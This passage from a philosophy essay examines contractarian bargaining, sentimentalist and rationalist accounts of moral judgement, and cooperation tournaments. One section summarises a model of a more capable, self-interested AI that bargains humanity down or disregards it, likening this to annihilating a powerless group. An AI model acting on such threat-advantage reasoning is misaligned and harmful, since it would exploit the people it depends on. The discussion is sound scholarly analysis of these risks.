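| 20 | 20 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The rule selects the split whose larger concession is smallest, which here is 30 and 15. Each payoff is on that person's own scale, so this doesn't mean that Anna ends up twice as happy as Ben. The proportions would be the same if Ben's scale ran to 300.

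Gauthier argues for the rule as follows. Anna and Ben can't agree unless one of them concedes at least half. Because they are equally rational, if conceding half were irrational for Anna, it would be irrational for Ben too, and they would never build the road. Conceding more than half is irrational, because they can make a deal in which neither has to. He thinks the result is also fair, since neither gains by making the other concede more than anyone has to.

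Gauthier assumes that the bargainers are equally rational. Their talents may be unequal, but an ideally rational self bargains for each of them, so nobody gains by being better at haggling. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, finds it odd that bargaining skill is the only talent people can't use, and suspects that Gauthier added the assumption to preserve the appearance of equal treatment.

### Sawdust in the stream

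Now suppose that Anna can tip sawdust into the stream without any loss to herself, which would bring Ben down to −10, and that the line of possible deals extends that far because Ben could agree to pay more for the road than it is worth to him. Anna's range now runs from 0 to 80, since a deal that gives her 80 leaves Ben at −10, no worse off than if they fail to agree. Ben's range runs from −10 to 30, which is still his best deal. Each again concedes half of their range, which now gives Anna 40 and Ben 10.

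For each extra unit of damage Anna can threaten, she gains one unit and Ben loses half a unit. If she could bring him down to −30, he would get nothing from the road. If she could bring him down to −40, he would accept an agreement that left him at −5. The agreement would be peaceful and Ben would be right to accept it, but he would be worse off than if he had never had Anna as a neighbour. Rawls had this sort of result in mind when he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be a principle of justice.

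Gauthier saw the difficulty in 1979, when he imagined a planet with two islands. The Purple People have built a just and prosperous society on one, and the Green People have squandered their resources on the other and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and could wipe them out without fear of retaliation. A party of "Hobbists" among the Purples proposes to do so and take the island. The other Purples cannot appeal to minimax concession against this proposal, because the principle applies only where both sides gain from an agreement, and the Purples would gain more from annihilating the Greens. Gauthier thought annihilating them would be wrong even if the Purples felt nothing for them. But he saw "no defense against the Hobbist" without some constraint on the starting point.

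*Morals by Agreement* (1986) supplies that constraint, which Gauthier calls the Lockean proviso because he adapted it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke. The proviso forbids a person to better their own situation through interaction that leaves someone else worse off than they could have expected if the first person had been absent. Without the sawmill upstream, Ben would have clean water and a payoff of 0, so Anna may not gain a bargaining advantage from the sawdust, and the bargain returns to 30 and 15. She may still refuse to build the road, because failing to improve Ben's situation does not worsen it. Gauthier rejects two rival starting points for bargaining. James Buchanan began from the outcome of uncooperative interaction, even if people had used force to reach it, and the economist John Harsanyi began from what each side could threaten.

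Gauthier has one argument that self-interest alone can support the proviso. *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics* (Morris, 1988) quotes him as saying that it would be irrational to be disposed to make unproductive transfers, which create no new goods and exchange no existing ones. The 5 units that Ben loses under threat are such a transfer, because he gets only Anna's restraint in return. If Ben is known never to make such transfers, Anna gains nothing by threatening him and loses the 30 she could have had from the road.

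This argument is good when Anna needs Ben and can't match his stubbornness. But she might adopt her own policy of never building a road for less than 40, and self-interest doesn't determine which of them should give way. And if she could ruin the fish farm, take over the ponds and make 50 from them, she would do better than by sharing the road fairly. She would then be in the Purples' position, and Ben's refusal wouldn't trouble her.

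Gauthier also argues that someone choosing principles without knowing which person she was would choose the proviso, but Anna knows that she lives upstream. Lehning thinks both of Gauthier's arguments assume their conclusions, and points out that although the theory is called "morals by agreement", nobody in it agrees to the rights that people bring to the bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if contractarians use prior moral norms to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement contributes, and if they use none, the outcome may not be moral. Self-interest seems to support the proviso among people who need one another and are fairly evenly matched, but not in the cases where people most need it.

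### An agreement nobody made

Suppose Anna and Ben build the road without ever discussing terms. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements then applies, because Ben can't hold Anna to a bargain she never struck. Eggers (2017), in *Applied ethics*, replies that contractarians think a moral rule binds Anna because following it serves her ends, not because she promised anything. He concedes that the imagined agreement may then look superfluous, since her interest alone explains why the rule binds her, but he regards this as a dispute about words.

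It matters more than that, because the imagined Anna and the real one have different interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, an imagined choice gives real people a reason only to the extent that they share, or can share, the reasons behind it. The imagined Anna accepts the proviso and settles for 30, but the real Anna has a heap of sawdust and could get 40. So Eggers's reply works for people who couldn't have done much better by force but is weakest for the powerful.

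### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a boy on a bridge is holding a stone while a stranger paddles a canoe underneath. On Gauthier's account, the boy shouldn't drop it because he does better as the kind of person who accepts rules against such things, since others will then cooperate with him. The canoeist's broken skull enters this explanation only indirectly, as the reason people like the canoeist would insist on the rule, whereas most people would say the injury itself is why the boy shouldn't drop the stone.

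Contractarians can reply that their argument is meant for people who don't already care about the canoeist and wouldn't be moved by an appeal to the canoeist's pain. Hume recommended designing political institutions as if every man were a knave, though he knew that most are not. Some contractarians justify morality in the same spirit, reasoning that if it can be justified even to knaves, people will have reason to follow it even when virtue is scarce. Gauthier adds that people who live under fair terms come to care about those terms and about one another.

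The reply explains why someone might want such an argument, but it doesn't make the boy's own benefit the right reason. Bargainers who assume that everyone is selfish may also settle for terms that people who trust one another would find wasteful. More seriously, a reason that depends on the boy's benefit disappears when the benefit does, so it protects the canoeist only while canoeists as a group have something to offer or withhold.

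### Those with nothing to offer

Hume imagined creatures who lived among us and could reason, but were so weak that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He concluded that we would owe them no justice, though he thought humanity would still require us to treat them gently. A strict contractarian can't add that requirement, because his theory doesn't assume that people have humane feelings.

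Eggers traces the exclusion of animals and infants to their lack of power. They can neither do harm from which others want protection nor provide benefits that others can't get more easily by force. Their inability to sign contracts is irrelevant, since nobody signs a hypothetical one. Hobbes accepted the consequence for newborn babies, whom a mother in the state of nature was free to "nourish, or expose". Gauthier accepted it too, writing that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". People who will live two centuries from now are in an even weaker position, since they can't harm anyone alive today.

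Some contractarians reply that fewer people are powerless than it seems. Many disabled people already contribute, or would with some accommodation, and for the rest Lawrence Becker proposed a social insurance scheme that everyone would have reason to join. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bargainers who know they are healthy probably wouldn't pay the same premiums as everyone else. They would if they didn't know, but Gauthier, unlike Rawls, lets bargainers know such facts about themselves.

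Other contractarians rely on bargainers who care about the weak to protect them. Suppose Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she promises not to hurt his dog, Rosko. Rosko is then protected without having done anything to earn it. Gauthier rules out such demands by assuming that bargainers take no interest in one another's interests, but Eggers argues that a contractarian needn't assume this. Two people can trade cherries for pears without sharing a taste, and Bob can bargain for Rosko's safety even if Jane doesn't care about Rosko. But Jane can demand something in return, so people who care about the weak end up making concessions to those who don't. And a stray dog gets no protection unless someone with bargaining power cares about strays.

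Shane Courtland tries to show how self-interest could protect the weak without relying on affection. He argues that people who torment the weak reveal a character that will make strong people avoid them as partners, and he cites evidence linking violence towards animals with violence towards humans. That may deter someone from torturing a cat in public, but it won't help a battery hen, because nobody thinks that a farmer who keeps hens in cages is likely to break his contracts.

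Contractualists avoid much of this by starting from a moral commitment. Behind Rawls's veil, Anna doesn't know whether she lives upstream, so she can't exploit the sawdust. If the payoffs were incomes and the two of them were a whole society, Rawls's rule of making the worst-off as well off as possible would give them 20 each. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, and Ben, however weak he is, can reasonably reject a principle that lets Anna foul his water. Because they start from that commitment, neither philosopher has much to say to someone who sees no need to justify himself to others. Animals are also a difficulty. Rawls's choosers know that they are rational agents, so they have no selfish reason to protect creatures that aren't. Scanlon says his account covers only part of morality, so he can condemn cruelty to animals on other grounds.

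### Machines at the table

A party to Gauthier's bargain must rank outcomes consistently, be able to keep its side of the bargain and have something that others want. A program that schedules a port's shipping could meet these conditions without experiencing anything, but a pig that is clearly suffering doesn't meet them. A contractarian would therefore have a moral reason to keep an agreement with the program, but no such reason to spare the pig unless some other party cared about it.

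Contractualism can lead to a similar ranking. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's political conception of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, so a machine that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. They don't think present systems qualify, and they doubt that artificial persons should have the same rights as human ones. But such a machine's standing would rest on its capacities rather than its usefulness, so it would keep that standing when a better model came out, whereas the port scheduler could lose its standing under Gauthier's scheme.

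*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humanity and a stronger AI over a single stock of resources. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed, not what it would have if the two had never met.

To illustrate the model, suppose the AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of the stock to be as well off as before. Suppose also that the AI is fully productive only if people get at least a tenth of the stock, which keeps their labour and institutions going, and that without them it would be 70 per cent as productive. Even an AI with no concern for people would then gain by giving up anything less than 30 per cent to keep them working. So any share for people between a fifth and three-tenths would leave both sides better off than they would be without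 each other.

But people may not get such a share. If a breakdown would leave them with half of what they had before, and the AI has all the bargaining power, it will offer them a tenth and they will accept. By Mohseni's formula for human welfare, that leaves them with about 62 per cent of what they had before. Once the AI can manage 80 per cent or more by itself, no division leaves both sides better off than if they had never met.

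People would then have to rely on threats. If the AI didn't need them at all, they could keep their fifth only if they were able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AI systems will become less dependent on people and harder to hurt as they grow more capable. New kinds of human work might keep AI systems dependent on people. Still, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who propose giving AI systems contract rights, set aside the most capable systems because they may not need anything from us.

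The Lockean proviso would protect people here, since it compares their situation with what they would have had without the AI. But a self-interested AI of that strength would have no more reason to accept the proviso than the Hobbist Purples had. Mohseni concludes that people without leverage will stay as well off as before only if the AI gives weight to their welfare as an end in itself. Matthew Barnett has argued, however, that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. That is true of harm done in self-defence or to force a better bargain. But the Hobbists still wanted the Greens' island, even though the Greens were no threat to the Purples and had nothing to bargain with.

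## The case that moral judgement needs feeling

It is hard to find a mistake in the reasoning of the Hobbists who planned to seize the Greens' island. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger. He thought that people use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but that only passions make them want anything. On this view the Hobbists may reason as well as anyone, but they lack a feeling that would make the plan repellent to them.

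Sentimentalists have argued that feeling plays several roles in morality, and an argument that it plays one may not show that it plays the others. Suppose Ruth, a care home worker who is running late, is dressing an old man with his door open to the corridor when she notices that he has turned his face to the wall. She weighs his embarrassment against the insulin injection due next door, and then she shuts his door. That evening she feels ashamed, and the next morning she apologises to him. Sympathy may have helped her notice that something was wrong, judge how much it mattered and act on it, and shame then made her put it right. At each point, a rationalist, who thinks that reasoning can discover what is right and move a person to do it, can ask whether she could have done the same without the feeling.

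### What makes Ruth shut the door

Hume thinks people reason in only two ways. They compare ideas, as in arithmetic, or they work out causes and effects from experience. Arithmetic alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much money will pay his debt. Knowledge of causes moves people only if they already care about the cause or the effect. Ruth may know that open doors embarrass people, but if she doesn't mind their embarrassment, knowing this won't get her to cross the room.

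Hume also argues that reason cannot oppose a passion directly. Anger, like thirst, does not represent the world as a belief does, so it cannot be false. Reason can only correct a belief that comes with the passion. If you want a fruit because you think it is delicious, you will stop wanting it when somebody convinces you that it isn't. The claim that passions represent nothing is the least convincing part of the argument, because Ruth's shame is about the open door. Hume could say that the shame merely accompanies a belief about the door, but without that belief, it is hard to see what would make the feeling shame rather than just a hot face.

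In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume applies the argument to morality. Moral opinions influence what people do, and reason alone cannot, so moral opinions cannot come from reason alone. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how closely opinion and conduct are linked, and lecture notes from the University of Texas point out that he does not make this clear. He may mean that anyone who thinks an act wrong must be at least slightly averse to doing it. Then his conclusion follows, but he has to deny that anyone could sincerely think cruelty wrong and not care at all. Or he may mean that moral opinions influence most people most of the time. In that case, reason might discover that cruelty is wrong, and a common desire to be decent might motivate people to avoid it.

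So a sentimentalist who wants to show that moral judgement, and not only moral conduct, needs feeling has to defend the tighter link. Hume himself wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". He was attacking philosophers who thought that moral truths must move every rational being, but the remark also fits a person who knows what is right and doesn't care.

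Immanuel Kant denied that a motive has to start from a feeling. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he imagines a kindly man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. The man helps someone anyway because he sees that he ought to, and Kant thinks his help now has real moral worth for the first time. Ruth might likewise shut the door at the end of a week that has left her too tired to feel anything for anyone. Kant allows that she would feel respect for the moral law, but thinks her reason produces this feeling. He therefore has to defend the claim that recognising a duty can move someone by itself, and he admitted that nobody could explain how it does. He also didn't want people to rely on duty alone, and later advised them not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because sympathy might get them to do what the thought of duty would not.

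Hume's answer to the case of the tired Ruth is that some passions are calm, such as kindness to children or a general wish for good. They "produce little emotion in the mind", so people know them mostly by their effects and mistake them for reason, which is quiet too. This answer makes his theory rather too hard to refute, since he can attribute any act of cool duty to a passion that nobody noticed. It also changes what the theory requires, because if kindness can move Ruth with hardly any sensation, the sensation may not be what moves her.

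### The sensible knave

This account of motive makes one kind of cheat very hard to argue with. In the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that no society could survive without respect for property, and that honesty is the best policy as a general rule. He follows the rule but takes advantage of all the exceptions. He cheats only when it will add a good deal to his fortune and do no great damage to society, and he keeps this reasoning to himself, whereas Hobbes's Foole might explain it to his neighbours.

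Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that satisfies him. If his heart does not rebel at the thought of treachery, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and others should expect him to act accordingly. The *Conclusion* adds that the knave may intend to cheat in moderation, but sooner or later a large temptation will get him caught. Even if he is never caught, he has traded the pleasure of looking back on his own conduct for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

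The warning about temptation works only against knaves with ordinary human weaknesses. It wouldn't apply to a program that estimated the risk of detection and had no greed. And losing a clear conscience matters only to someone who would have enjoyed having one. Hume therefore explains why honest people don't envy the knave, but he gives the knave no reason to reform. Gauthier hoped to provide one by showing the knave that he was making a mistake by his own standards. The *Conclusion* suggests that this would address the wrong problem, since people who fall short in their duty to society would wish to be generous and humane, but fall short "because they do not feel themselves such."

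Sympathy can even lead us to side with the knave. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume notes that a single act of justice may do no good, as when a judge takes from a poor man to give to a rich one, and that only the whole scheme benefits everyone. Suppose the knave finds a miser's wallet and gives the money to a family who can't pay their rent. Anyone who sympathised only with the people involved might approve. To object, they would have to care about the general practice of returning lost property, and Hume concedes that general things stir the imagination less than particular ones.

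### Noticing what is wrong and deciding how much it matters

Hume describes feelings as passing from one person to another the way motion passes between strings wound to the same tension. In his account, people infer a feeling from its causes or effects, so Hume would feel pity and terror on seeing a surgeon's assistants heat the irons, before the operation began. Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), which sets out to explain how people judge their neighbours and then themselves, gives imagination a larger role. Smith thinks we sympathise by picturing ourselves in another person's situation, so we can feel something on his behalf that he does not feel himself. If the old man had dementia and didn't mind the open door, Ruth might still blush for him, but a helper who responded only to signs of distress would not react, because he would show none.

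But Ruth could have noticed the problem in another way. Her employer may have taught her always to shut doors, and she could follow that rule even on days when she felt no sympathy. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that how an agent gets morally relevant information doesn't matter as long as it gets it. People already get much of it by hearing that someone is in pain, or by reading about a violation of rights. This seems right for situations that somebody has foreseen or described. Feeling is probably more useful where nobody has said that anything is wrong, although an agent that reads faces well enough might pick up the same cues without sharing the emotion.

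Noticing that a fact matters morally is more than noticing the fact. In Lumen Learning's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume presents the rationalists' case with the example of a prisoner on trial. The prisoner first tries to disprove the facts, then argues that the act would have been innocent and lawful even if he had done it. A rationalist can ask why the court, which uses reason to settle the facts, would need a different faculty to decide whether the act was justified.

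Hume's best-known answer is the example of an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys it. He thinks this case contains every relation that reasoning can find in the murder of a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. He answers the objection that a sapling has no will by saying that a will is only the cause of the killing. But a son who murders his mother knows who she is and intends her death. Reasoning can discover both facts, so a rationalist can say that they explain why we blame the son and not the sapling. Hume can still ask why those facts should matter to anyone, which is a better challenge to the rationalist than the tree example.

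A more common complaint about sympathy is that it is partial. People feel more for friends than for strangers, and more for compatriots than for foreigners. Hume raised this difficulty himself, noting that the English approve of the same qualities in China as at home, even though their sympathy is weaker at that distance. He answers that people correct for their position, much as they know that a beautiful face is no plainer at twenty paces. Otherwise they could not talk sensibly to one another, because each would praise and blame only from his own position. A man may feel more warmly towards his own diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, the Roman patriot, without calling the servant more admirable. When people cannot change their feelings, they at least correct their language.

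That last concession weakens the case. If the man feels more warmly towards his servant but still judges Brutus more admirable, his verdict is not a report of what he feels. Hume takes it to mean that he would admire Brutus more if he were as close to Brutus as to his servant. But someone could know how people would react without having any reaction of his own, and a rationalist will say that reason makes the correction.

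Smith thinks conscience corrects our partiality to ourselves. People learn to look at their own conduct as an impartial spectator would, someone well informed with no stake in the matter. Smith imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed the whole population of China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, whereas he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger would horrify him. Smith thinks benevolence is too weak to explain this. He credits "reason, principle, conscience", through which the man sees that he is only one person among many.

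The spectator still judges by sympathising. He approves of a neighbour's resentment at a farmer who leaves for Florida without keeping his promise, because he can share it, but he would not share a wish to burn down the farmer's house. So for Smith, impartial thought sets the point of view, and feeling determines how much each thing matters. Rationalists need another way to decide how much each thing matters. Ruth could rank a missed injection above a few minutes' embarrassment by asking what the residents would choose if either might be in the other's place. This would be a better guide than her sympathies if she disliked the woman next door. The residents' choices presumably depend on what they feel, but Ruth would only need to know their feelings, not share them. Other feelings get in the way of moral judgement. Semler cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin's suggestion that unmanned weapons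 might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor frustration.

### Conscience after the event

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect approached a human's. He thought people feel remorse because hunger and the desire for revenge, though strong at the time, fade once satisfied and are hard to recall at full strength, while concern for companions and for their good opinion is always present. A man who has stolen food looks back when he is full, compares a weak memory of hunger with the concern for others he still feels, and wishes he had acted differently. Swallows will leave a late brood to die in the nest when the urge to migrate becomes too strong. Darwin thought a mother swallow would feel agonizing remorse if she could picture her chicks after arriving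 in the south.

The swallow has social instincts but feels no remorse, so on this account feeling is not enough for conscience, which also needs memory and reflection. Darwin added that it needs language, which lets a community tell its members what it expects of them.

Patricia Churchland keeps these ingredients but puts more emphasis on learning. In her book *Conscience*, which TechTalks quotes, she defines conscience as a person's judgement about what is normally right or wrong, which typically, but not always, reflects the standards of a group the person feels attached to. The instinct to care comes from brain circuits that evolved to make mammals look after themselves and their young. Other circuits let people learn their group's norms through imitation and reward. Ruth's shame would then come partly from an inherited disposition to care and partly from what someone taught her about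 doors.

Even so, a conscience can be wrong. Darwin thought that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because his conscience has absorbed the standards of a slave-owning town. His affection for Jim stops him from obeying it. A sentimentalist can argue that affection led Huck to act rightly, but a rationalist will want to know how he could tell which feeling to trust. Churchland's definition leaves room for a person to reject the group's standards, but because it is only a definition, it provides no test for when she should.

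Rationalists can also ask what guilt does that a good memory for mistakes could not. Ruth could recognise that she had humiliated the old man, apologise and change her routine without feeling bad. But guilt hurts even if nobody has found out, so it deters people in exactly the cases that the sensible knave looks for. An agent that felt nothing could keep a perfect record of its wrongs, but the record would change its conduct only if it already wanted to do less wrong.

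### Machines that feel nothing

In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) asked whether artificial agents are really agents and what moral significance their appearance has. A year later he argued that if morality depends on emotions, robots that merely follow rules would resemble psychopaths and therefore be dangerous. The robots of the time had no feelings, and he doubted that anyone could establish whether a future robot had them. But because people also rely on appearances with one another, he suggested that a robot might learn to create the appearance of emotion well enough to become "quasi-moral", and that this would be less deceptive than it sounds.

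His argument depends on appearances being as good a basis for trust in a robot as in a person, which is doubtful. A blush is informative because people can't easily produce one at will, and because it tends to come from a state that also affects what they do next. But a manufacturer could build a robot that blushes after doing something wrong and does it again the next day. A robot's blush would be a reason to trust it only if the blush were similarly connected to its later conduct, and that connection would matter more than the blush itself.

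In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a human being does but has no experiences. Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a zombie could not be a moral agent, however convincing its behaviour, and that the same is true of algorithms because they also lack experiences. Suppose a woman asks one to get off her foot because it hurts. Véliz doubts that something that has never felt pain would be responding to that reason, even if it moved. In her view, an AI's "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Following Hume, she holds that beliefs alone cannot produce moral motivation, and she concludes that beings that do not feel cannot value anything or act for moral reasons.

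Véliz also predicts that nobody will build a machine that can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them unless it is sentient, meaning that it can feel pleasure and pain. She expects other machines to pursue proxies for morality. A robot told not to make people cry, for example, would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but they would always need more exceptions. She also wrote that you cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it differently. That no longer describes how machines behave, since language models often revise an answer when a user objects and refuse some tasks. Véliz could still say that they do not understand the objection, but her argument would then have to rest on the absence of felt pain, because the machines are no longer so rigid.

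Semler denies that felt experience is necessary. She takes capacities that moral agents need and argues that a being without experiences could have each of them. It could act intentionally, because beliefs, desires and intentions need not feel like anything. A teacher, for example, may want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any desire for it. Such a being could also have moral concepts. It would not know how pain feels, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act and that causing it is bad.

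Such a being could respond to moral reasons as well. Semler's example is a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the danger, treat it as a reason not to go that way, and be able to change his route because of it. Finally, the being could understand why an act was wrong, in the sense that it could follow an explanation, give one in its own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

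Hume's idea of calm passions leaves room for Semler's view of motive. Contemporary Humeans define a desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, whatever it feels like. Semler infers that a being that felt nothing could still desire that other people be well off. It might even have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own. Semler and Véliz can both appeal to Hume because they disagree about what a passion is. Véliz has to defend the premise that caring must be felt, and Semler has to defend the premise that a state counts as caring if it functions as caring does.

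Véliz and Semler disagree most about understanding. Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain. She accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler replies that our own experience often contributes little. A woman who has sometimes been sad does not thereby understand depression, and people know that it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they cannot imagine how its pain feels. But the woman has been sad, and everyone who worries about octopuses has been hurt, so these cases can't show what a being would understand if it had never felt anything. Semler concedes that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks her opponents have to explain why it is not enough to know that pain is bad, and why having felt a little of it would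 supply what is missing.

One possible explanation is that a being that had only been told pain is bad would be relying on someone else's word, while anyone who has burned a hand has her own evidence. Experience would then help justify moral beliefs. But holding a belief on trust would not obviously prevent the being from understanding it or acting on it.

Even if Semler is right, such machines should not necessarily take over every kind of moral decision. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that conscious agents should make some decisions, especially those involving relationships or certain kinds of responsibility. A machine might decide as well as a human, but it would have no felt emotions and no welfare of its own.

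### Whose decision it is

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in concluding that moral problems belong to particular people in a way that sums do not. He imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that has learned from ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Another man, Brian, uses an app to work out the compound interest on a mortgage. Brian has done nothing foolish, but Adam seems shallow, and if he later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision and not the app's.

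This is persuasive about Adam, but he would have been just as shallow if he had obeyed a panel of human ethicists without thinking. To show that machines cannot be moral, Sparrow needs two further premises. One is that only a being capable of remorse can face a moral decision as its own. The other is that we can make sense of remorse only in a creature with a life that guilt could blight and a face and body that could express it. Without such a life, face and body, he argues, nobody could tell real remorse from a show of it. He makes a similar point about advice, where the same sentence can be profound from someone whose life gives it weight but banal on a tea towel, and a machine has had no such life.

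The premise about faces and bodies looks weaker than the premise about remorse. People accept an apology by letter, but they do know that a human being wrote it. Engineers can also examine a network's internal states as well as its output. If they found a state that worked as remorse does, that would count against a simple charge of play-acting, though it would not show that the machine felt anything. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow (2025) extends his case from moral advice to assertion in general. He argues that if machines cannot be responsible for what they produce, this also limits when their output can give anyone a reason to believe something.

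Véliz worries that if people start blaming algorithms, the companies that design and use them may escape blame. This practical concern is a good reason to keep holding the companies responsible, but it has no bearing on what a machine can understand.

Churchland gives feeling a central place in the human conscience, but she declined to say whether a machine would need it. Animals need feelings of reward to learn about their surroundings, she told TechTalks, but this may not be true of artificial networks: "We just don't know." A network can produce complicated results without proteins or membranes, and nobody knows what else it can do without. Engineers may have to build in something like emotions, and she expected them to try things and see what works. Their results could settle whether a machine needs something like emotions to learn and follow moral norms. If a machine managed without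 them, Véliz would be wrong in her prediction, but she could still deny that it understood why the norms mattered.

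## What models and computer tournaments show

Researchers first tested theories of cooperation on machines using programs far simpler than neural networks. Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and readers of computer magazines to submit programs to play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each entry played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. In each round, players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

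Fourteen programs entered the first tournament, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod ran a second tournament with 63 strategies, and tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a game. Over 151 rounds, the average length of a game in the second tournament, a program that always defects gets 155 points against tit-for-tat's 150. But two such defectors earn only 151 each against each other, while two tit-for-tat players earn 453 each. Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to five features: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to beat its opponent, and it is easy to understand.

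How well a strategy does depends on which others it plays against. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Players cooperated three-quarters of the time, which is unusually often, partly because many entrants had heard about the first tournament and written something similar to its winner. When Knight and colleagues made one move in a hundred go wrong at random, tit-for-tat lost its lead. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another accident. In a tournament with 209 newer strategies added, programs tuned by automated training took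 most of the top places, and they seem to have done so partly by exploiting weaker players.

Gauthier had a different reservation, that tit-for-tat involves no moral constraint. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating gets 5 points and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. If the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, a purely selfish player can do no better than cooperate. In Axelrod's second tournament that chance was meant to be over 99 per cent. The farmer bound for Florida, though, is in his last round. Some theorists reply that real life contains few such one-off games. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of Danielson's book, suggests that they say this mainly because they assume rational agents could not cooperate in one.

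### Danielson's players

In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson studied the one-off game. He wrote his players in Prolog, a logic-based programming language, and let each examine the other's principle before moving. *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, by the legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994), gives the fullest short account of the results and is also one of the sharper critiques of them.

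Four of the players matter most here. The unconditional cooperator and the defector ignore what they learn about their partner. The conditional cooperator, a simple form of Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. The reciprocal cooperator, Danielson's invention, cooperates only with players whose cooperation depends on its own, so it defects against anyone who would have cooperated regardless.

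The table shows each player's move against each partner and what the player earns, using the earlier payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The last column assumes each player meets all four kinds equally often.

| Player | Meets unconditional cooperator | Meets defector | Meets conditional cooperator | Meets reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | cooperates, 2/3 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 2/3 | cooperates, 0 | 0.33 |
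| **Defector** | defects, 1 | defects, 1/3 | defects, 1/3 | defects, 1/3 | 0.50 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | cooperates, 2/3 | defects, 1/3 | cooperates, 2/3 | cooperates, 2/3 | 0.58 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | defects, 1 | defects, 1/3 | cooperates, 2/3 | cooperates, 2/3 | 0.67 |

The reciprocal cooperator ranks first, and its whole lead over the conditional cooperator comes from the first column. Danielson thought Gauthier's account of rationality had a gap. A self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate regardless. Philipps compares two merchants, one who always sells at a fair price and one who does so only if the customer bargains.

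Gauthier replied that Danielson had made a "moral monster". Danielson answered that kindness to the naive helps the wicked, and the payoffs support him. In a population of unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and defectors, the defectors earn more than the conditional cooperators whenever the unconditional cooperators outnumber the conditional ones. Nothing prevents the unconditional cooperators from becoming more numerous, because the two kinds of cooperator earn exactly the same when there are no defectors. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they always earn more than the defectors, however many unconditional cooperators there are.

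Gauthier himself compared the policy to a farmer killing the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps offers a human equivalent, getting rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He thinks this version makes it clear that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. He seems right about morality, but his example doesn't refute Danielson's point about stability. Exploiting the innocent can make a population safer from defectors, even though the innocent still have grounds for complaint.

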